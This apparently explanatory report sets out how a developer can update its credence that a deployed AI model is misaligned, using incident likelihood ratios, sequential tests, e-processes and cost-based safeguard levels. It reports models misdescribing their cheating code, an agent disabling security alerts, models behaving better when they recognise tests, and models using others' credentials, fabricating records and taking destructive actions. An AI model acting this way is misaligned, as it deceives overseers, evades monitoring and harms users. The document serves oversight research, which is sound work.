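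Auditors also have to examine the model's work rather than its description of that work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 tasks it could cheat on, and an automatic grader marked some attempts as cheating. After reading the model's explanations, peralice first thought the grader was wrong, but then found that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, enough to misdescribe what the solutions did.

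### Incidents

A single incident can change the developer's credence that a model is misaligned far more than a week of clean work can. Suppose the model copies a password to an outside address, and the developer thinks a misaligned model is 20 times as likely as an aligned one to do this in a given week. If the odds of misalignment were 1 to 9, they become 20 to 9, and the credence rises from 10% to 69%. A second, independent incident of the same strength raises the odds to 400 to 9, or about 98%.

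These results depend heavily on how often aligned models do the same thing. If the chance is 20% for a misaligned model and 1% for an aligned one, the ratio is 20. If the aligned figure is really 4%, the ratio is 5 and the credence rises only to 36%. The developer is best placed to measure the aligned figure, because it can search the logs of earlier models for similar events. The search has to cover events that nobody complained about at the time, or the figure will be too low.

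The developer should also set the incident categories and their ratios before the deployment starts. After an alarming event, people can easily describe it in a way that seems to fit only a misaligned model or, if they have a deadline, as an ordinary slip.

The figure of 98% requires the two incidents to be independent. Suppose a model uses an engineer's login without permission on Monday and again on Tuesday, on another machine, and investigators find that both machines had the same setup file, which pointed to that login. Once the developer knows about Monday's incident and the file, Tuesday's incident is likely whether or not the model is aligned, so multiplying by 20 again would count much of the same evidence twice. If a misaligned model now has a 90% chance of repeating the behavior and an aligned one has an 80% chance, the ratio is 1.125, and the credence goes from 69% to 71%.

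In general, the ratio for a second incident has to compare how likely that incident is for a misaligned model and for an aligned one, given that the first has happened. Finding the file should also change the ratio for Monday, because an aligned model might well have followed it too. If that ratio drops from 20 to 2, the credence after Monday is only 18%. Flags within a single task can also share a cause, so ten flagged steps that follow from one bad decision count as one incident.

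### Telling a mistake from a deliberate act

Misaligned models make mistakes too. If both kinds of model make a certain mistake at a low rate *m*, and a misaligned model also does the same thing deliberately at a low rate *k*, then:

likelihood ratio of the incident = (*m* + *k*) / *m* = 1 + *k* / *m*

Suppose models overwrite the wrong file by mistake in 50 tasks out of 10,000, and a misaligned model does it on purpose in another 5. The incident is then only 1.1 times as likely with a misaligned model as with an aligned one. For this ratio to reach 20, deliberate acts have to be 19 times as common as mistakes that look the same. Incidents that are almost never accidental therefore matter most as evidence, even if they do little damage. As models become more reliable, mistakes become rarer, and each remaining incident becomes stronger evidence of misalignment if the rate of deliberate acts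 stays the same.

The log alone often can't show whether an agent was trying to evade monitoring or had misunderstood an instruction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which an agent turned off security alerts. The user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications. To a reviewer who didn't know about the instruction, the log would look like an attempt to avoid detection.

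Investigators can check what information the model had and what it could have gained. They can also run the task again many times with a clearer instruction. If the behaviour disappears, that is evidence of a misreading. Suppose this result has a 90% chance after a mistake and a 10% chance after a deliberate act, and the incident itself had a ratio of 20:

1. An aligned model could only have made a mistake, so the chance of the result is 90%.
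2. For a misaligned model, the chance that the incident was a mistake is 1 in 20, so the chance of the result is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14%.
3. The ratio for the result is 14% divided by 90%, or about 0.16, which brings the credence down from 69% to 26%.

The 26% credence is still well above the original 10% because the rerun could have had the same result if the act had been deliberate. For example, a model might exploit an unclear instruction and stop when the instruction is clear. Signs of concealment would raise the credence, although a model can also remove evidence unintentionally, such as by deleting logs to free up disk space.

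Some deliberate acts are hard to classify even with evidence of what happened inside the model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that analysis is right, the actions were knowing violations, not misreadings or signs of a hidden aim. They therefore count much more toward the developer's credence that the model knowingly commits violations than toward its credence that the model has aims of its own.

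### How detailed the record has to be

All of this depends on what the developer records. A log that contains only "two incidents" leaves open whether there were two mistakes, two deliberate acts or one of each. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad quantified the effect of such missing detail using their self-driving car monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

The assessor in this example is 90% confident from the start that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. After a long clean record, the assessor reaches 95% confidence in a less demanding limit. Then the monitor fails once, and the question is how many more clean decisions it takes to get back to 95%. If there were about 900 billion clean decisions before the failure, the answers are roughly:

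| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, but not which kind | 10 billion |
| Which kind occurred, with a minimum rate for each kind | 10 trillion |
| Which kind occurred, with a minimum rate only for failures overall | No number is enough |

The assessor with the least information recovers confidence most easily. In the last row, a good monitor might never make this particular kind of error, so on the most pessimistic reading, a single such error means the monitor is not good. An assessor who doesn't know the kind of failure never considers this possibility. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the most pessimistic answer only for the facts the assessor supplies.

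When the type of each failure can no longer be determined, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating confidence for every possible combination of types and keeping the lowest result. An AI developer with two unexplained incidents could do the same, treating each incident as either a mistake or a deliberate act. The result would often be too alarming to be useful, so developers have good reason to investigate incidents while the evidence is fresh.

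The study also describes a useful log, which records the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision so that someone can later judge whether the decision was right. That judgement is difficult when the monitor stepped in, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. An AI developer whose monitor blocks a command has the same difficulty, and may have to run the command in an isolated copy of the system to see what it would have done. Salako and Muhammad's calculations leave out near misses and differences in severity, and they assume that these judgements are correct.

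### Tests that the model recognises

In a test, the developer chooses the situation, so it can include temptations that rarely come up in ordinary work. Suppose an aligned model fails a certain test 2% of the time and a misaligned one fails it 40% of the time. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 20 (40% divided by 2%), and a pass has a ratio of 0.61 (60% divided by 98%). One pass lowers a 10% credence in misalignment to 6.4%, about as much as a clean week does in the first example.

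This assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real work. If a misaligned model recognises the test 70% of the time and then behaves as an aligned model would, the ratio for a pass rises to 0.88, and the credence falls only to 8.9%. Ten passes would lower the credence to about 3.1% if the model recognised each test independently. But recognition probably depends on features that the tests share. If 70% of misaligned models would recognise all ten, the credence stays at about 7.2%, and more tests of the same kind will not lower it.

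Published measurements from November 2026 suggest that 70% is realistic. According to Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Good behaviour in real work can therefore have the same weakness as a pass in a test.

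The models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and the study covered only six models, but the result matters for the likelihood ratio of a failure. If misaligned models fail 40% of the time and an aligned model fails 20% of the time because it misjudges the test's purpose, the ratio is 2, whereas it would be 20 if the aligned model failed only 2% of the time.

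How often models mention a test is only a lower limit on how often they recognise one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated without prompting fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer that tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that its tests were becoming more convincing.

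Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect when a model silently recognizes an evaluation. They trained an open model to put a certain symbol in its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, but not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods that read a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. The researchers consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues.

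Asking models directly gives something closer to an upper limit. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models sort 746 transcripts into evaluations and real use. Their main measure, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest. But the scores also depended on the wording of the question and on which model produced the transcripts, and Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly.

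But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour in response, and the calculation requires the share of tests on which a misaligned model would do both. Evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

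*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, the 43% can't be converted into a likelihood ratio. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining treats the results as no evidence either way, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.

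More realistic tests deserve more weight. OpenAI argues that tests should match real work in kind and length. It built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that improvements on them led to safer behaviour in production. Developers need this kind of check before they give a test much weight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week external project to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception.

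OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists adversarial auditing, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These findings are useful for fixing problems, but they don't measure how often the problems occur. A determined enough search will probably find something wrong even with an aligned model, so finding something in such a search has a likelihood ratio near 1. The kind of misbehaviour and how hard the agents had to push to get it are more informative about the model.

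### What carries over when something changes

Copies of one model share the same disposition, so the developer can pool evidence from all of them. Fifty copies that do 20 tasks each provide as much evidence as one copy that does 1,000 similar tasks. An incident by one copy raises the developer's credence that all of them are misaligned, so it makes little sense to restrict only that copy, unless the cause is specific to it, such as a faulty instruction or something in its stored memory.

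Memory can also make the record outdated even when the model stays the same. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues point out in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, software and workflows change, so developers have to keep renewing the evidence. They reviewed 262 papers on validating such systems, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

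A new version is a different model, and how much of the old record applies to it depends on how similar the two are. One simple approach is to estimate the probability *s* that the new version has kept the old one's disposition:

new credence = *s* × old credence + (1 − *s*) × starting credence for a fresh model

With *s* at 0.7 and a fresh start at 10%, an old credence of 2% becomes 4.4%, and one of 69% becomes 51%. There is no established way to measure *s*. A low value is prudent after a good record and a high one after a bad record, since further training may have removed only the visible signs of a problem.

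Developers need to revise the likelihood ratios as well as the credence. Infobae reports OpenAI's observation that a test environment which seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. When peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a dishonest shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share had fallen only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single environment, but they suggest that a developer who used Fable 5.1 to estimate how much recognising a test affects behaviour would have badly underestimated the effect in Fable 5.2.

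When a model is given a new kind of work, how often it makes mistakes changes, and so does how much an incident counts. An error that is common when a model writes tests might be very rare when it manages servers. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in operating environment. The developer will usually notice when the work changes, but not necessarily when the model starts to treat the same work differently. In Solozobov's experiments, monitoring the incoming transactions always detected a change in the transactions themselves, but never a change in which ones were fraudulent if the transactions looked the same as before.

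Giving a model new tools weakens the favorable evidence about it more than the unfavorable evidence. A clean record is almost no evidence about how the model will use access it never had. But an earlier incident that investigators judged deliberate keeps most of its weight, because it was evidence about the model's disposition, and the model could do more harm by acting on that disposition with the new access.

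## Updating the credence as evidence accumulates

A deployment that runs for months produces a long series of likelihood ratios, and the developer has to combine them. If the weeks are independent, it can multiply them:

*L* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₜ

Here *r*₁ is the ratio for the first week and *r*ₜ is the ratio for the latest. The product *L* is the likelihood ratio for the whole record. If the weeks are not independent, each ratio must account for the earlier weeks. Deciding how large *L* must be before the developer acts is harder than calculating it.

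Suppose again that a coding model does 1,000 tasks a week, that a misaligned model would do something harmful in 1 task in 1,000, and that the developer would notice half of these acts. Suppose also that aligned and misaligned models both cause a similar-looking incident by accident in 2% of weeks. A clean week still has a likelihood ratio of 0.61, because the accidents are equally likely either way. A week with an incident has a probability of 40.6% if the model is misaligned and 2% if it is aligned, so its likelihood ratio is about 20.

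### Repeated Bayesian updating

The most direct method multiplies the starting odds by *L*:

odds after *t* weeks = starting odds × *L*

From a starting credence of 10%, two clean weeks lower it to 3.9%, an incident in the third week raises it to 45%, and a clean fourth week lowers it to 33%. If the incident had come in the first week, the credence would have jumped to 69% and then fallen to the same 33%. The order of events doesn't affect the final credence, but a deployment rule that tightened safeguards at 50% would have done so only if the incident had come first.

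A developer that is unsure how often a misaligned model would do harm can keep a separate probability for each possible rate and update them every week. Suppose it assigns 90% to an aligned model, 5% to a misaligned model that does harm in 1 task in 1,000, and 5% to one that does harm in 1 task in 100,000. An incident in the first week raises the credence that the model is misaligned from 10% to 54%. After ten clean weeks, the same incident raises it only from 5.1% to 6.8%, because the clean weeks have almost ruled out a model that does harm often, and if the model does harm very rarely, the incident was probably an accident. This reasoning holds only if the model's behaviour hasn't changed since the clean weeks.

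The developer can update its credence as often as it likes. If its starting credence and likelihood ratios are right, the model is misaligned in 70% of the cases where the developer arrives at a credence of 70%. But the starting credence is often little better than a guess, so a developer may also want a limit on false alarms that doesn't depend on it.

### Why repeated significance tests go wrong

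The familiar way to limit false alarms is a significance test. The developer calculates a p-value, the probability that an aligned model would produce a record at least as bad as the one observed, and acts if the p-value is below a threshold such as 5%. If the developer runs the test only once, at a time chosen in advance, a 5% threshold gives an aligned model at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

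If the developer tests every week, an aligned model gets a new chance to fail each time. With a separate test on each week's data and a 1% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Retesting the whole record each week increases the chance of a false alarm less, because successive records overlap. For normally distributed data, testing the accumulated record at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points produces a false alarm about 19% of the time.

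The false-alarm rate keeps climbing, however. If the model is aligned, the gap between the number of incidents so far and the number expected wanders at random. Its typical size after *n* weeks is proportional to √*n*, and so is the gap that the test allows. Given enough time, the gap will exceed any fixed multiple of √*n*. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, a person who continuously checks the p-value is therefore certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

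### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test for this situation in 1945. The developer chooses two error rates. One is α, the chance of concluding that an aligned model is misaligned, and the other is β, the chance of concluding that a misaligned model is aligned. After each week it does one of three things:

- If *L* is at least (1 − β)/α, it stops and concludes that the model is misaligned.
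- If *L* is at most β/(1 − α), it stops and concludes that the model is aligned.
- Otherwise, it collects another week of evidence.

Every record that ends the test at the upper bound *A* is at least *A* times as probable with a misaligned model as with an aligned one. Together, these records have a probability of 1 − β with a misaligned model and α with an aligned one, so 1 − β is at least *A* × α, and *A* can be no more than (1 − β)/α. The same argument in reverse gives a limit on the lower bound. Wald used these limits as the bounds, which keeps the error rates close to the chosen ones or below them.

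With α at 0.01 and β at 0.05, the upper bound is 0.95/0.01, or 95, and the lower bound is 0.05/0.99, or 0.0505. Two independent incidents bring *L* to about 400, above the upper bound. *L* is also above it with two incidents and one or two clean weeks, but with three clean weeks *L* is about 92 and the test continues. Without any incident, the test ends after six weeks, because the ratio for a clean week is 0.6065 before rounding and 0.6065⁶ is 0.0498, below the lower bound.

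These numbers change greatly with the assumed rate of harm:

| Harmful acts by a misaligned model | Clean weeks to reach 0.0505 | Ratio for a week with an incident | Such weeks in a row to reach 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 60 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 598 | 1.24 | 21 |

The 598 weeks are about eleven and a half years without an incident. Such a run is unrealistic, because an aligned model that has accidents in 2% of weeks would have about 12 in that time, and each would push *L* back up. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) describes Wald's bounds on the expected length of the test, which are inversely proportional to the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For harm in 1 task in 100,000, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 5,500 weeks, or more than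 a century, to clear an aligned model. For harm in 1 task in 1,000, the average is about seven weeks.

Wald's test has the shortest average time to a decision among tests with the same error rates, when the observations are independent and the two hypotheses are fully specified. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz with proving this in 1948. A developer that wants a faster answer therefore needs stronger evidence rather than a better calculation, for example from audits that catch a larger share of harmful acts.

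The developer also needs that evidence promptly. If it notices only 10% of harmful acts within the week and another 40% about two months later, as can happen in what Solozobov calls a blind period, reaching the lower bound takes 30 clean weeks on the prompt evidence alone. Adding the late evidence as it arrives shortens this to about 14 weeks, compared with the original six.

The stated error rates are approximate because *L* moves in jumps. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) notes that exact thresholds are generally hard to obtain. In the example with harm in 1 task in 1,000, a second incident takes *L* far past 95, and the actual false-alarm rate is about 0.3% rather than 1%. Statisticians call this excess "overshoot", and *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) is about removing it. That paper's references include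 an application of the test to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of them. His case is unusually similar to this one because the killings had to be found among a doctor's patient deaths, most of which are natural.

The miss rate β holds only for the kind of misaligned model that the developer assumed. If the developer designs a test with a β of 5% for a model that does harm in 1 task in 1,000, a model that does harm in 1 task in 100,000 will pass more than 99% of the time.

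A result from Wald's test also isn't a credence, because it leaves out the starting credence. An *L* of 95 raises a starting credence of 10% to 91%, but raises one of 0.1% to only about 9%.

### E-processes

Wald's test requires the developer to keep going until *L* reaches one of the bounds. In practice, a developer may want to stop early because a product launch is due, or carry on for another month because something looked odd. An e-process allows this. It is a running number *E* that never goes below zero and whose expected value, if the model is aligned, is at most 1 at whatever moment the developer stops. The rule is:

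raise an alarm when *E* ≥ 1/α

For an α of 0.01, the threshold is 100. By Ville's inequality, an aligned model has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it, however often the developer checks and however long the deployment lasts.

The product *L* is itself an e-process. If the model is aligned, 98% of weeks are clean and multiply *L* by 0.6065, and 2% contain an incident and multiply it by about 20.28. The average multiplier is 0.98 × 0.6065 + 0.02 × 20.28, which is 1. *L* therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, plays only fair games and can't go into debt. If more than 1 in 100 such gamblers reached 100 dollars and stopped, the average money held across all the gamblers would be above 1 dollar, which is impossible in fair games.

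The false-alarm limit also applies to credences. A developer that starts with a 10% credence that the model is misaligned reaches 50% when *L* is 9, so if the model is aligned, the chance that the credence ever reaches 50% is at most 1 in 9. If the developer starts at 1%, *L* has to reach 99, and the chance is at most about 1%.

An e-process is useful here because its limit on false alarms doesn't depend on how a misaligned model would behave. If the developer guesses the rate of harm wrongly, the alarm may come late or never, but the average multiplier for an aligned model is still 1. The limit does depend on the accident rate for aligned models. If they have accidents in 4% of weeks and the developer has assumed 2%, the average multiplier is 1.39 and the 1% limit no longer holds. A cautious developer would therefore base the ratios on the highest accident rate it considers plausible. At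 4%, an incident has a ratio of about 10.4, and two in a row bring *L* to 109, which is just enough for an alarm, though one clean week between them would prevent it.

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is aligned. To limit the chance of clearing a misaligned model, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) suggests swapping the hypotheses, which means tracking 1/*L*. For a 5% limit, 1/*L* has to reach 20 before the model is cleared, and six clean weeks bring it to 20.1. But this limit, like β, is only as reliable as the assumed rate of harm.

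E-processes generally give up little compared with other sequential tests. In *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) cite a result that any sequential test with false-alarm rate α is equivalent to comparing some e-process with 1/α. They also prove that sequential tests that are optimal in the long run can be combined into e-processes that grow at the best possible rate.

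Sadhuka and colleagues apply the idea to single tasks. They take a verifier, a model that scores each step an AI agent takes, and use its scores to decide as early as possible whether the task will fail. They train a classifier on finished tasks to estimate the odds of failure after each step. By Bayes' rule, dividing these odds by the odds before the first step gives the likelihood ratio. The estimate is imperfect, so the bet isn't exactly fair and 1/α is not a safe threshold. They therefore record the highest value the estimated ratio reaches in each of a set of successful tasks, and set the threshold so that few of those tasks would have crossed it.

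Across six datasets and three agents, this method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives tested. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the formula requires 299 known successes, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm. A developer can easily collect 299 successful coding tasks, so this form of calibration works for a monitor of single tasks. It doesn't work for a rule about the whole deployment, because a developer can't collect 299 complete deployments of models known to be aligned.

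### Auditors who choose what to check next

Auditors usually follow their suspicions. If a model mishandles one database migration, they look at more migrations. A sample chosen in this way says nothing reliable about the model's average performance, and ordinary tests assume that the auditor planned the sample beforehand. Zhou and colleagues show what an auditor can still conclude, using two opposed hypotheses:

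- **The model's hypothesis** is that it has no failure mode. Every group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the total meets a minimum score.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that their way of searching will find a failure mode within a set budget of checks.

Strong evidence against the model's hypothesis means the auditor has found a weakness, while strong evidence against the auditor's means the model has passed this particular audit. Each hypothesis has its own e-process, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 1/α.

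A few checks can be enough. Suppose the minimum score is 80% and the auditor bets that a certain group of inputs scores only 50%. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20, which four failures in a row would reach. If the group does score 50%, the audit should take about 15 checks on average. The auditor can switch to another group at any point, because if every group meets the minimum, no sequence of bets has a positive expected return.

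Zhou and colleagues tested this by simulating an AI system that did worse on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could reach a verdict in 15 to 25 checks. They also audited a language model that extracted information about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

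A pass takes longer to establish than a failure and is weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, no test valid at every stopping time can reject the auditor's hypothesis any better than chance, because an auditor who has found nothing may still find something on the next check. When they used fixed sampling plans that were poor at finding the weakness, flawed systems often passed. Such a pass is correct for that audit, but a developer could easily mistake it for evidence that the system has no weaknesses. It supports that conclusion only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

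Twenty checks are enough only if failures are common once the auditor looks at the right kind of input. In the experiments, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of inputs. If a misaligned model does harm in 1 of 1,000 tasks of a certain kind, 20 audits of such tasks will find nothing about 98% of the time. The method also assumes that the model's score on an input is the same whether or not it is being audited, which may be false for a model that can recognise an audit.

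### When the model's behaviour changes midway

All of these calculations are slow to detect a model that behaves well for a year and then starts to do harm, because new incidents must first offset the good record. After 52 clean weeks, *L* is about 5 in a trillion. Even if every week after that contained an incident, *L* would take 11 weeks to reach 95. The model's behavior could change because of new permissions or something in its memory, or because it was misaligned and had been waiting for an opportunity.

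The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, removes this balance. It uses logarithms, so that multiplying ratios becomes adding scores:

new score = max(0, old score + ln *r*)

A clean week subtracts 0.5 from the score and an incident adds 3, but the score can't go below zero. The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, such as ln 95 (about 4.55). Two incidents with no more than two clean weeks between them will trigger an alarm, no matter how long the record was clean before them. If the model starts to do harm in 1 task in 1,000, the alarm comes after about five and a half weeks on average. After a clean year, the original *L* would take more than 33 weeks.

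The test assumes that the developer knows how the model behaves before and after the change, but not when the change happens. The drawback is a weaker guarantee, because an aligned model will eventually trigger a false alarm and the developer can control only how long this takes on average. With these numbers, the average is about 870 weeks, or nearly 17 years. A company with 50 separate deployments should therefore expect a false alarm about every four months.

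Zhou and colleagues use a related method that keeps the permanent limit. It starts a new product of ratios every week, in case the change happened then, and adds the products using weights that total 1. This sum is also an e-process, so the alarm threshold is 1/α. Each product counts for only a fraction of its value, so the alarm tends to come later.

Bayesian updating can also allow for changes in the model's behaviour if the developer assumes, for example, a 0.1% chance each week that an aligned model starts to behave like a misaligned one. The credence that the model is misaligned then levels off at about 0.15% during a long period without incidents, instead of falling towards zero, and a single incident raises it to about 5%.

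Suppose a model has 30 clean weeks, then an incident, a clean week, and incidents in weeks 33 and 34. The methods give very different results:

| Method | Result by the end of week 34 |
|---|---|
| Bayesian updating from 10%, no change possible | Credence of 0.02% |
| Bayesian updating from 10%, 0.1% chance of change each week | Credence of 93% |
| Wald's test | Ended in week 6 and found the model aligned |
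| E-process, threshold of 100 | *L* is 0.0015, so no alarm |
| E-process that allows for change, equal weights over 100 weeks | Alarm in week 34 |
| Cumulative-sum test, threshold of ln 95 | Alarm in week 33 |

Three incidents in four weeks, after none in the previous 30, would worry most engineers, but methods that ignore the possibility of change miss this pattern. For a long deployment, Bayesian updating that assumes a small chance of change each week is probably the best basis for the credence, because it gives the developer a probability to act on. The cumulative-sum test is a useful check because it needs no starting credence. Both methods depend on incidents the developer can see, and neither helps much against a model that does harm in 1 task in 100,000.

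### Joining the estimate to automatic regulation

In the methods above, a person or a separate rule decides what to do about the result. CENTRY, the system that Banerjee and Raju propose, also chooses the response. It watches an AI system's inputs and actions without access to its internal workings, and repeats a cycle:

1. It predicts the next interaction.
2. It measures surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to what then happened.
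3. It infers hidden risk states for the system's data, hardware and model, and gives each a rating between 0 and 1.
4. It selects an intervention, such as removing a data source, limiting computing power or requiring human approval.
5. It updates its predictions and its policy for choosing interventions.

The policy weighs expected surprise, risk above a set limit and the cost of the intervention. A surprising action can be harmless and an expected one harmful, so Banerjee and Raju base interventions on the ratings and not on surprise alone.

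Their main guarantee is that, with at least a chosen probability, every risk stays within its budget for a set period. This holds only if the estimated chance of exceeding each budget is never too low by more than a known margin, and if interventions can keep those estimates below their limits. If a developer wanted 95% confidence over 52 weeks and divided the remaining 5% equally among the three risks and those weeks, each risk could have only about a 0.03% chance of exceeding its budget in any given week. One model's record could never show whether an estimate that small was accurate.

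Other results assume much of what a developer would want to find out. The limit on how long CENTRY takes to detect a change applies only if its filter has an accurate model of the new behaviour from the moment the change occurs. The proof that its ratings approach the true risks assumes that its estimates of the hidden states approach the true states. Another result shows that intervention lowers expected risk, provided interventions work often enough to outweigh any growth in risk when they fail. Banerjee and Raju state these conditions and call several of them strong.

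In Banerjee and Raju's worked example, a medical assistant tells a clinician that two drugs need no special monitoring, and cites no source. CENTRY had assigned such an answer a 4% probability, so the surprise is 3.22, above the limit of 2.5. CENTRY rates the data risk at 0.977, disables an unreliable source, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. The predicted rating then falls to 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers, including the formula by which the intervention reduces the risk, so the fall is assumed rather than measured. They have not yet tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark datasets.

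Unlike a simple running product, CENTRY does account for the effect of an intervention on later evidence. Suppose a developer tightens safeguards and this halves the rate at which a misaligned model could do harm, from 1 task in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A clean week now has a ratio of 0.78 instead of 0.61, so reaching Wald's lower bound takes 12 clean weeks instead of 6. If the developer kept using 0.61, the credence would fall too quickly, and the developer could mistake the effect of the stricter safeguards for evidence that the model didn't need them.

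## Choosing safeguards for each level of credence

A developer can't choose safeguards from its credence alone. It also needs to know what each safeguard level costs and how much damage a misaligned model could do under it. For each level, the expected cost of a week is:

weekly cost = cost of the safeguards + *p* × weekly harm if the model is misaligned and acting

Here *p* is the credence that the model is misaligned. The cost of the safeguards includes auditors' time, delays and the work that the model can't do. It can also include accidents that aligned and misaligned models cause equally often. The developer then picks the level of safeguards with the lowest total.

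### Thresholds from costs

Take the coding model from the earlier example, with its three safeguard levels, and let one unit be $10,000. The figures are purely illustrative:

| Level | Cost of safeguards | Harm if misaligned and acting | Expected weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 100 | 1 + 100*p* |
| Medium | 5 | 20 | 5 + 20*p* |
| Pause | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Medium safeguards cost 4 units a week more than light ones and prevent 80 units of harm if the model is misaligned. If *p* is the credence that it is misaligned, they are worth the money when 80*p* is more than 4, or *p* is above 5%. A pause costs another 15 units and prevents the remaining 20 units of harm, so it is worthwhile when 20*p* is more than 15, or *p* is above 75%. Light safeguards are therefore best below 5%, medium ones from 5% to 75%, and a pause above 75%.

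The credences from the earlier examples lead to these choices:

| Evidence so far | Credence | Light | Medium | Pause | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11 | 7 | 20 | Medium |
| Two clean weeks | 3.9% | 4.9 | 5.8 | 20 | Light |
| One serious incident | 69% | 70 | 18.8 | 20 | Medium |
| Two independent serious incidents | 98% | 99 | 24.6 | 20 | Pause |

It can be reasonable to keep using a model that is probably misaligned, as the developer does here at 69%. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be rational to delegate some decisions to an AI with different values. The paper compares this to using a financial adviser who charges fees that the client would rather not pay. Being willing to delegate every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating one kind of decision can make sense even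 with a fairly misaligned AI if it is accurate enough or can do enough that people can't. Medium safeguards limit delegation in this way by removing the model's riskiest permissions.

Still, medium safeguards beat a pause by only 1.2 units at 69%, which is too little to rely on when all the figures are estimates. The loss from a pause also depends on what the developer can use instead. If an older, better-understood model could do most of the work, the developer might lose 8 units a week instead of 20, and the threshold for pausing would fall from 75% to 15%. A developer that keeps such a model ready would therefore be justified in pausing on much weaker evidence.

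With these safeguard costs, the medium level is worth using only if it prevents more than about 21% of the harm possible under light safeguards. If it prevents less, the developer should go straight from light safeguards to a pause at a credence of 19%.

### Why the worst harm can matter more than the credence

If both harm figures are ten times larger and the safeguards cost the same, the thresholds fall to 0.5% and 7.5%. At the starting credence of 10%, the expected total cost per week is then 101 units with light safeguards, 25 with medium ones and 20 with a pause, so the developer should pause before it has seen any incidents.

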